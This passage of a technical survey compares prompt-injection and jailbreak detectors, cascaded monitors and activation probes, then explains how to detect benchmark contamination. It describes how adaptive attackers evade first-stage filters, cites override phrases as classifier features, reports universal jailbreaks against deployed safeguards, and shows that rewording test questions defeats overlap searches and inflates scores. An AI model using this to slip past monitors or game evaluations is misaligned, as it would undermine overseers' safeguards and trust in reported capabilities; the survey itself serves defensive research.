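If 30% of the attacks in a classifier's training data contain the word "password" but few of the harmless prompts do, people who have forgotten their passwords will trigger many false alarms. If the developer adds harmless prompts about passwords until the word is equally common in both sets, its weight falls to zero. The classifier then has to rely on other features, such as phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Corll saw a similar change in practice. Classifiers trained on poorly matched data relied on fragments of words such as "secret" and "confidential", while those trained on matched data relied more on signs of an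 attempt to take control.

### How much of the gain comes from matching

Corll tested the effect of matching using an earlier, larger version of the data, keeping the model type the same and raising the share of matched training data from zero to 100%. F1 rose by about 0.05, from 0.788 to 0.837. The gap between the final linear classifier and Prompt Guard 2 was 0.33. If matching helped the final classifier by the same amount, it would explain about 15% of that gap.

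F1 rose further, from 0.835 to 0.926, when Corll reorganised and cleaned the data. But the test set changed too, so this increase does not isolate the effect of matching. Some early results were also too high because prompts appeared in both the training and test data. This affected 18.6% of the evaluation data for the unmatched baseline and 7% for an early matched version. Corll corrected the problem before the later comparisons.

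Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the linear classifier was trained for the task it was tested on. Its training and test prompts covered the same four languages and eight attack types, and followed the same definition of an attack. Prompt Guard 2 was not trained on that definition. The study shows that someone with a few thousand well-chosen examples may do better to train a simple classifier than to use a general one at its default settings. Corll did not train a neural model on the matched data, so the study cannot show whether good data matters more than model size.

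The ranking reversed on harmless documents about security, such as research papers and training material that quote attacks. The linear classifier flagged 51.9% of them, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. A classifier cannot determine from character sequences whether a writer is giving an instruction or discussing one.

### Linear and neural classifiers with the same training data

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, gives a better comparison of model types. They trained a linear classifier that uses single words and word pairs as features, and fine-tuned two pretrained language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, on the same 27,093 prompts. They then tested all three on ordinary prompts, text from specialised fields, and harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks.

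| Measure | Linear | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary test prompts | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Hard harmless prompts flagged | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Lowest rate on hard harmless prompts with F1 of at least 0.95 | 24% | 28% | 23% |
| F1 on text from specialised fields | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |

DeBERTa was clearly better than the linear classifier on ordinary text. The linear classifier's F1 scores were almost as high, but it flagged four times as many ordinary harmless prompts. At a million prompts a day, it would raise about 51,000 false alarms, compared with 12,000 for DeBERTa.

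All three classifiers performed badly on the hard harmless prompts. The rates in the table are for the 872 prompts about security and related topics that came from public collections. No threshold gave any of the classifiers an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data while flagging no more than 10% of the hard harmless prompts. The lowest rates were between 23% and 28%, and finding them required the test labels, which an operator choosing a threshold in advance would not have.

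The linear classifier gave high weights to words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard", "system" and "guidelines", which helps explain its errors. About 23% of the hard harmless prompts contained terms associated with overriding instructions, and 39% mentioned systems, tools or context. The classifier assigned an attack probability of 0.717 to a question about why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt. A simple list of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of a larger hard set that included prompts written by the researchers.

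The neural classifiers may rely on similar words, although Shire and Kim did not examine their internal features. DeBERTa's wrong predictions often had very high confidence. In one training run, it gave 32% of the larger hard set an attack probability of at least 0.9. A threshold high enough to let most of these prompts through would also have missed many attacks.

More training data helped only with prompts like those the researchers added. They trained the neural classifiers on another 419 harmless examples they had written about security. DeBERTa's false positive rate on similar hand-written prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but its rate on prompts from public collections barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no clear difference to the rate on public prompts. Corll's approach may have the same problem, since matching can remove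 the shortcuts a developer knows about and leave others in place.

### Specialised text and unstable thresholds

A neural classifier is not always more robust than a linear one when the subject changes. The linear classifier caught 92% of attacks written in the style of programming requests, while DistilBERT caught 44%. The two flagged similar amounts of harmless legal text, although DistilBERT's rate varied widely between training runs. DeBERTa had the best overall F1 on specialised text, but the linear classifier was close behind.

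Formatting caused more false alarms than subject matter. Shire and Kim embedded hard harmless prompts in structured data, surrounded them with other text, or gave them an opening that resembled a system prompt. All three classifiers flagged 78% to 81% of these modified prompts. Agents often receive text in similar formats, so an operator should include such formats in the calibration set.

The neural classifiers also needed a new threshold after each training run. Over five runs that differed only in random seed, the threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 for DeBERTa and from 0.112 to 0.664 for DistilBERT. The linear classifier's threshold was 0.518 every time because its training always reached the same solution.

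This instability had little effect on F1. When most scores are near 0 or 1, any threshold in between classifies nearly all prompts the same way, so small chance differences in the validation data determine which one performs best. An operator should still recalibrate on harmless text after every training run, because an old threshold could give a very different false positive rate.

### Rankings that change with the test data

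In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda compared linear and neural detectors on several test sets. They trained each model on only 694 prompts and repeated the experiment with three different splits of the data. The table shows the average detection rate at a 5% false positive rate.

| Test set | Linear word classifier | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 62% | 94% |
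| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 28% | 52% |
| New injections and harmless prompts with attack-like words | 54% | 60% |

The best detector depended on both the test data and the measure. DeBERTa was far ahead on the first two test sets. On the third, the difference between DeBERTa and the linear classifier was much smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 37 percentage points for DeBERTa and 10 for the linear classifier). The linear classifier had the highest macro-F1 of any model on that set, 0.81. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts at a threshold chosen in advance.

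The third test set was difficult because its harmless prompts contained words that often occur in attacks. Akinrele and Gowda tried to improve the linear classifier by adding flags for suspicious phrases. This helped slightly on data from the original sources, but on the third set the detection rate at 5% false positives fell from 54% to 5%. The flags had made the classifier rely more on phrases that the harmless prompts shared with attacks.

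The small training set may explain why the linear classifier was so far behind on data from familiar sources. A linear classifier has to learn the importance of each word from the labelled examples, while a pretrained neural model already represents similar words in similar ways. With the much larger training set in PIDS-Bench, the gap in F1 was only about 0.02. This explanation needs a direct test because the two studies used different data, but it suggests that linear classifiers are a better choice with thousands of labelled prompts than with a few hundred.

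### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing scores from different papers is unreliable. For example, ProtectAI's DeBERTa-based neural detector had an F1 of 0.54 on an early test set of Corll's and 0.90 in PIDS-Bench. In Akinrele and Gowda's study, its macro-F1 was 0.45 on the test set with attack-like harmless prompts and 0.72 on a more conventional set of injections. Nobody had retrained it for any of these tests. A linear classifier could therefore look much better or much worse than this detector, depending on which paper the detector's score came from.

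Testing on data from the same sources as the training set also favours the new detector. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.92 for a set of small neural networks on 50 prompts, but acknowledges that some information from the training data might have leaked into the test. On 200 prompts from a separate benchmark, the AUC was only 0.747. The paper cites an analysis by Fomin, who found that ordinary train-test splits can raise AUC by up to 8.4 points compared with testing on a dataset entirely excluded from training.

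A comparison of model types should use the same training data, test data and false positive rate for each. PIDS-Bench comes closest to this for linear and neural classifiers, and DeBERTa performs better in it on ordinary prompts. Corll's comparison helps with the more practical choice between training a simple classifier and installing an existing one, but only for someone whose traffic resembles Corll's data. Even then, both detectors should have thresholds set for the same false positive rate.

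Google's self-reflection results on Gemini 1.5 provide the fairest comparison of perplexity filters and learned classifiers because both faced the same attacks and had similar false positive rates. The learned method did much better on fluent attacks, but perplexity did slightly better on Beam Search attacks against Flash, catching 75% compared with 69%. These figures apply only to static attackers. The Gemini 2.0 results include adaptive attackers but no false positive rates for the learned classifiers, so we can't tell from them how much protection an operator could get at an acceptable number of false alarms.

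None of the four main studies compares a perplexity filter with a linear n-gram classifier on the same prompts. The studies of linear classifiers used only static attacks, so they do not show how well these classifiers resist an attacker who rewords attacks to evade them. A linear classifier relies on new attacks sharing n-grams with those in its training data, which an adaptive attacker would try to avoid. Adapting attacks to the bigram perplexity filter restored most of their success. Running the same kind of experiment on a linear classifier, with both detectors set to a 0.1% false positive rate, would show whether training on labelled examples gives any lasting advantage over simply measuring how unusual a prompt is.

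## Using a cheap filter as the first stage of a larger system

An operator can combine a monitor that uses little compute with an accurate one that uses much more. In series, also called a cascade, the first monitor scores everything and passes only what it flags to the second, which makes the decision. In parallel, both monitors score everything and either can raise an alarm.

### The arithmetic of two stages

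Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the average cost of a series as:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute the two stages use per input, and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. Attacks are too rare to affect the average much. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per input and passes on 5% of traffic to a second stage that uses 100, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units.

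Suppose the cheap stage catches 70% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless texts, while the expensive stage catches 95% and flags 1%. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

| Measure | Cheap stage alone | Expensive stage alone | Series | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 70% | 95% | 66.5% | 98.5% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 5.95% |
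| Average cost | 1 | 100 | 6 | 101 |

When the stages run in series, both must flag a text, so their flagging rates multiply. When they run in parallel, the system misses an attack only if both stages miss it, which happens 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the time. The parallel system catches more attacks than the second stage alone but raises about six times as many false alarms.

### Why the errors are rarely independent

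Two detectors often fail on the same texts. They may have learned from similar examples, or the texts may be hard for any detector.

Figures in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 report on the model's safety tests, suggest that prompt checks and output checks miss many of the same conversations. On a difficult set of biology conversations, the monitoring system caught 87.7% by checking prompts, 89.7% by checking output, and 94.8% overall. On cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If "overall" means that either check raised an alarm, independent errors would have given about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The second check therefore added much less than it would have if the errors were independent, especially on cybersecurity.

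In the worked example, dependence between the two stages has little effect on the combined detection rate, which must lie between 65% and 70%, but it can have a much larger effect on false alarms. If the first stage flags every harmless text that the second stage flags, the combined false positive rate is 1%, compared with 0.05% if the stages are independent. A lecture on computer viruses, for example, could easily trigger both stages.

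An adaptive attacker creates a worse kind of dependence. After finding attacks that the first stage misses, the attacker can choose to use only those, and the second stage never receives them. The 70% detection rate doesn't apply to this attacker because it came from a different mixture of attacks.

### How to tune the first stage

A series can never catch more attacks than its first stage does:

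series detection = d₁ × (share of those attacks that the second stage also flags) ≤ d₁

If the operator can tolerate missing only 1% of attacks at the first stage, d₁ must be at least 99%. The operator should therefore set the first threshold low enough to send nearly all known attacks to the second stage, then check whether that stage can handle the share of harmless traffic sent with them. This reverses the usual procedure, which starts from an acceptable false positive rate.

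A perplexity filter cannot meet this requirement against fluent attacks. In Google's tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, putting the perplexity filter in front of self-reflection would have cut detection of fluent attacks from at least 99% to zero. Lowering the threshold would not help where fluent attacks score like harmless prompts, because sending 99% of the attacks to the second stage would mean sending it 99% of all traffic. The system would then use an average of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 units.

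Perplexity is more useful for detecting gibberish in parallel with the main classifier. The combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the individual rates, so a rule like NVIDIA's, which flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts in the company's tests, would add at most 0.04 percentage points on similar traffic. This improves detection but doesn't save computation, because the operator still runs the main classifier on everything.

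Perplexity can also be one input to a trained model, as in Alon and Kamfonas's classifier. But such a model needs inputs other than perplexity and length to recognise attacks written in ordinary English.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025, were separate neural models that checked prompts and answers. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

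The written rules cover harmless topics as well as dangerous ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), training on examples of the harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier with fewer false alarms can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which processes each answer together with its prompt. An answer in coded language can look harmless without the prompt that set up the code. This change increased compute use by half, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations.

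| System | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, the team set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the large classifier. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, so the cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 43% of the compute needed to run the large one on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute. The probe uses almost none and sends on 5.5%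 of traffic, which reduces the total to about an eighth of the first cascade's.

The first cascade also used a more efficient large classifier than the earlier exchange classifier, and that change alone cut compute by a factor of three. Only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8 therefore came from the cascade itself.

In the final system, the classifier does not overrule the probe. The decision on an escalated exchange uses a weighted sum of both scores:

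final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team ran this system as a shadow deployment on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, so it scored real queries without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or roughly one for every 110 exchanges that the probe escalated.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The improvement in the table is smaller because the team's own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of production queries.

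The evidence on robustness is also limited. The team counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system and one in 198,000 on the newest. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and if the attempts were independent, one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The two systems also protected different models. The results are good evidence of a large saving in computation but much weaker evidence of better protection. Expert testers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, meaning attacks that work on most questions in a domain, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

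### Probes as a cheap first stage

A linear probe multiplies a model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results:

p = σ( w · h + b )

Here h is the list of activations at one token, w and b are learned, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A probe that uses 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many.

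When the protected model supplies the probabilities, calculating perplexity takes about as little extra compute as running a probe. A probe can also learn to detect fluent attacks, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations. A business that uses another company's model through an online service usually lacks that access. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model.

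Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the test does not show how the probe performs against an attacker who targets it.

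Probes do less well on some other tasks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers consider false positive rates of 20% to 40% acceptable when a flag only triggers further analysis. At a 30% rate, if the probe used no extra compute and the second stage used 100 units per conversation, the system would use an average of 30 units per conversation.

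Their cascade sends the conversations with scores closest to the median to the stronger model, because those classifications are the least certain. This works in their test data, where half the conversations are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic with one attack per 10,000 prompts, the median prompt is plainly harmless, so an operator would need a different rule.

Kramár and colleagues used a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe cleared prompts that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide.

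The probe missed fewer attacks than Flash when they used publicly known jailbreaks (2.4% compared with 8.7%), but more when another model had disguised them as stories (42% compared with 21%). An attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single probe. The probe computes its more complex terms only when the simpler ones leave the result uncertain, and this often performed as well as computing every term.

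### OpenAI's topic filter

The first stage of OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 uses fast classifiers to check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, rather than whether it contains an attack. A flag from any one classifier sends the conversation to a second model, which reasons about OpenAI's policy and blocks high-risk responses. The classifiers therefore work in parallel within a two-stage series. This reduces first-stage misses, which the second model cannot correct because it receives only flagged conversations.

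The second stage takes too much computation to run on everything. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a similar reasoning model with downloadable weights, OpenAI warns that the model can be slow and need a lot of computation. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design. OpenAI reports detection rates of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity but no false positive rate, so the results are hard to compare with Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers could not. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch,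 but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

### What to do after a flag

The table gives a limit on the false positive rate for each response to a flag. These limits are rough judgements for a large general service, not published standards.

| Response | Effect of a false alarm | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | The user gets no answer | 0.1% |
| Answer with a weaker model | The answer may be worse | 1% |
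| Rewrite the prompt | The meaning may change | 1% |
| Send it to a stronger check | The user may wait longer | 5–10%, or more if the budget allows |
| Log it for account review | Nothing, unless alarms accumulate | A few percent |

At a million harmless requests a day, Anthropic's rate of 0.05% would mean 500 wrongful refusals.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them makes false alarms less disruptive. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic usually sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to an attacker. Anthropic blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It acknowledges in its billing guide that it tuned the safeguards for robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes triggered them. Even with the fallback, there were too many false alarms. In August 2026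 Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Rewriting can disrupt a gibberish suffix, which depends on its exact tokens. But rewriting is risky for code, quotations and legal text, where small changes matter. The Purple Problem study found that it offers limited protection against an adaptive attacker.

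A stronger check can run while the user waits. OpenAI's activation classifiers pause an answer when they detect a possible problem, and the answer resumes if a second check finds it harmless. Interruptions are more disruptive for agents, which may take hundreds of steps. If each step of a 200-step task has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of such tasks will stop at least once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's monitors may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but if the task runs through the API, it stops.

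More false alarms are acceptable when the filter logs prompts, because a reviewer can wait for a pattern before acting. Suppose an account sends 100 harmless prompts and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of five or more alarms is about 0.3%. An attacker whose prompts trigger the monitor 30% of the time would average 30 alarms per 100 prompts.

In practice, however, false alarms tend to cluster on particular users. A toxicologist or security researcher may trigger the same classifier every day, so simply counting alarms per account would single out legitimate specialists. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool for this reason, and offers verified researchers separate access. Alarms for gibberish should cause less of this trouble on a service for ordinary conversation, but on one that handles code or many languages, the operator would have to check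 which users trigger them repeatedly before relying on a count.

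## Searching training data for benchmark questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. If the training data contains the questions or their answers (contamination), a high score may partly reflect memorization rather than ability.

Contamination matters for safety because developers rely on benchmark scores when deciding whether and how to release a model. OpenAI uses coding evaluations in decisions under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Contamination makes a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous skills, but safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

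### The overlap procedure

Someone with access to the training data can search it in five steps:

1. Normalise the text. A program puts the benchmark and the corpus into the same form, for example by removing capitals and punctuation, so that formatting does not hide a match.
2. Choose a unit (words, tokens or characters) and a length.
3. Search the corpus for every sequence of that length in each benchmark item, or for a sample of them.
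4. Set the share of sequences that must match before the item counts as contaminated.
5. Compare the model's score on all the items with its score on the clean ones.

If c is the share of items that the search flags, the last step gives:

estimated gain = score on all items − score on clean items = c × (score on flagged items − score on clean items)

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's questions are contaminated, and the model answers 90% of those correctly and 60% of the others. Its overall score is 69%, which is 9 points above its score on the clean questions, so the estimated gain from contamination is 9 points. If the search finds only a third of the contaminated questions, the rest stay in the "clean" set and raise the model's score on that set to 66.7%. The estimated gain then falls to 2.3 points, although the true inflation is the same.

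### The rules developers have used

Developers have used very different rules. For GPT-2, OpenAI measured the share of a test set's 8-grams that also occurred in the training data, and found an average of 3.2%, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). Later rules classify individual items:

| Model or project | What the search looks for | When an item counts as contaminated |
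|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 13-grams | Any match |
| PaLM (2022) | 8-grams | At least 70% match |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Three random 50-character strings | Any match |
| Infini-gram mini (2025) | 50-character strings, one starting at each word | "Suspicious" from 20%, "dirty" from 80% |

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses a broad rule meant to flag anything that might be contaminated, so that the remaining items are almost certainly clean. The rule in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) removes spaces and symbols before matching, and takes less computation because it samples only three strings per item. The 80% cut-off in Infini-gram mini is much stricter, since an item must match almost completely to count as contaminated. Contamination rates under these rules are therefore not comparable.

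### What a few changed words do

A 60-word question has 60 − 13 + 1 = 48 different 13-grams. Changing one word in the middle removes the 13 that contain it and leaves 35, so the GPT-3 rule still flags the question. Three changes can remove at most 39, so at least 9 remain. Changing words 13, 26, 39 and 52 removes all 48, because no unchanged run is longer than 12 words. The GPT-3 rule then does not flag the question, although 56 of its 60 words are unchanged.

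The next table applies the other rules to the same question, assuming that every word has five letters and that each replacement is a completely different word of the same length.

| Rule | One changed word | Four changed words |
|---|---|---|
| Any 13-gram | 35 of 48 match: flagged | None match: missed |
| 70% of 8-grams | 45 of 53 match (85%): flagged | 21 of 53 match (40%): missed |
| Three random 50-character strings | 99% chance of a flag | 44% chance of a flag |
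| 80% of 50-character strings | 43 of 52 match (83%): dirty | 16 of 52 match (31%): suspicious |

Shorter sequences are more likely to survive editing, so a rule that accepts a few short matches is less likely to miss a copied question because of incidental changes. No sequence length catches every copy, because a question that someone has completely rewritten may contain no long sequence from the original.

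### Exact search at internet scale

The suffix array described earlier makes a large corpus fast to search, but it takes up about six times as much space as the text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a more compact structure called an FM-index, which is common in genetics.

An FM-index stores a rearranged copy of the text. Imagine listing every suffix of the text in alphabetical order, then writing down the character that comes just before each one. For "banana", with $ marking the end, the list is:

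| Row | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | a |
| 2 | a$ | n |
| 3 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | na$ | a |
| 7 | nana$ | a |

The index keeps the last column, which is enough to reconstruct the text. To count the occurrences of "ana", the program works backwards from the final letter:

1. Suffixes that start with "a" are in rows 2 to 4.
2. Two of those rows have "n" before the suffix, so "na" occurs twice. Those suffixes are in rows 6 and 7.
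3. Both of those rows have "a" before the suffix, so "ana" occurs twice.

Each step needs only counts of letters in the last column, so the number of steps depends on the length of the search string and not on the size of the corpus. The column also compresses well. To find where a match occurs, the program needs positions from the suffix array, but the index stores only every 32nd entry and the program computes the others as needed.

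The resulting index is 44% of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in the equivalent of 50 days on one server with 128 virtual processors. A full suffix array for the same text would have filled about 270 terabytes. The smaller index is slower to search than a suffix array. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but a 1,000-character string can take 25 seconds.

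The team searched several text collections for items from 24 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of dirty items for some of these benchmarks in the Pile (a 2020 training set), DCLM-baseline (filtered web pages up to 2022) and two web crawls from early 2025.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
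| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval (short Python tasks) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

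Older benchmarks built from web material have the highest rates, and some newer ones are starting to appear in recent crawls. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so its 10% rate represents three questions. The team searched for SQuAD's reading passages instead of its questions, so those figures need particular care.

Xu and colleagues also used a language model to classify the dirty items. In DCLM-baseline, 83% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 11% appeared without any answer. In the first 2025 crawl, the figures were 58% and 30%.

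Leaked answers usually help a model more than leaked questions. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with test data planted in the training set. On SQuAD, adding only the text raised the average F1 from 9.1 to 9.8, while also adding the prompts and answers raised it to 11.5. On a sentiment test, however, the text alone helped more. On three of the four datasets, scores rose with the first few copies of the test data but began to fall at around ten, and with 20 copies they were sometimes lower than with none.

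### Innocent matches

Overlap rules can also flag questions that give the model no unfair advantage. The GPT-3 search flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading comprehension benchmarks. The researchers inspected the matches and found the source passages in the training data, but not the questions and answers. The search also flagged a quarter of a German–English translation test, mostly because news snippets appeared in the training data without their translations.

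Multiple-choice questions cause similar errors. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two different algebra problems that match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". Very short questions can match by chance. Xu and colleagues found the benchmark question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue.

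Normalisation can create false matches too. In one GPT-3 test, the model had to remove stray symbols from a word. The overlap search ignored those symbols, so it matched the puzzles to ordinary words.

An auditor should read a sample of the matches before reporting a rate and check, above all, whether the answer appears with the question.

### Which overlap measure best predicts inflated scores

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tested four overlap measures on seven models and 13 benchmarks. They used the estimated gain defined above to compare how well the measures identified questions on which models did unusually well.

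The longest single match, as a share of the question's length, was the best measure overall. It showed a statistically significant gain for 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 33 to 37 for measures that add up all the matches.

The longest match can be more informative than total overlap because it separates a real copy from a collection of stock phrases. Suppose a 60-token question contains six common phrases of eight tokens, each from a different document. Total overlap is then 48/60, or 80%, while the longest match is only 8/60, or 13%. If a single document contains 48 consecutive tokens of the question, both measures are 80%.

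The team also found that:

- Matches of eight tokens worked better than longer ones on nearly every benchmark. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, raising the minimum from eight tokens to ten cut the share of questions with any match from 68% to 34%, and many of the excluded questions had inflated scores.
- A single occurrence in the corpus was enough to matter. Ignoring rare matches missed contaminated questions.
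- Allowing a few mismatched tokens made almost no difference, because it hardly changed which questions ranked as most contaminated.
- The best cut-off varied between benchmarks. Mathematical word problems needed one above zero to exclude meaningless matches such as "a mosaic with chips of".

For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain from contamination was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The GPT-3 paper had found negligible effects on most benchmarks. Singh and colleagues attribute such findings partly to detection rules that missed too many contaminated questions.

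These estimates may be too high. The researchers chose each cut-off because it gave the strongest evidence of a gain, and picking the best of many results tends to exaggerate the gain. Questions that resemble web text may also be easier for any model. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on clean PIQA questions, and its developers suspected this was the reason, because a model 25 times smaller had a similar drop. Training one model with the questions and another without them would show how much the questions raise the score, but this is very expensive for a large model.

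### Reworded questions

In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that overlap rules can fail badly when the wording changes. They used a language model to reword benchmark questions, then trained open models on the reworded versions.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

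The trained model scored higher on HumanEval than GPT-4, which scored 67.0 at the time. In the team's detection tests on MMLU and HumanEval, a 10-gram search found none of the reworded questions. It also missed translations into Chinese and into other programming languages.

The training was much more concentrated than accidental contamination would be. For MMLU, the models trained on the reworded test set 16 times. The experiment therefore shows how much a developer could gain by cheating, but it is only weak evidence of how far ordinary web data inflates scores.

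Yang and colleagues proposed a two-stage search for reworded benchmark questions. An embedding model first converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program retrieves the training examples most similar to each benchmark question. A stronger language model (GPT-4 in the study) then checks whether any of these examples is a reworded version of the question.

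The second stage is needed because no single similarity threshold suits every subject. A threshold that works for abstract algebra misses reworded sociology questions, while a lower one flags many unrelated algebra problems. On reworded and translated questions from three MMLU subjects, the F1 of embedding search alone varied between 0 and 1, depending on the subject and the embedding model. With the judge, F1 was between 0.94 and 0.99 on these questions and at least 0.97 on reworded and translated HumanEval tasks.

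These scores come from sets of 200 pairs, half reworded copies and half random pairs. In real use, the judge classifies the most similar examples in a large corpus, which are much harder to distinguish from reworded copies than random pairs are. True copies are also much rarer, so precision will be lower at the same error rates.

Yang and colleagues did not report how long their method took or how much it cost. It calls the judge once for each candidate paired with a benchmark question, so one candidate for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks requires only 164 calls. The embedding stage takes more computation because it processes the whole corpus.

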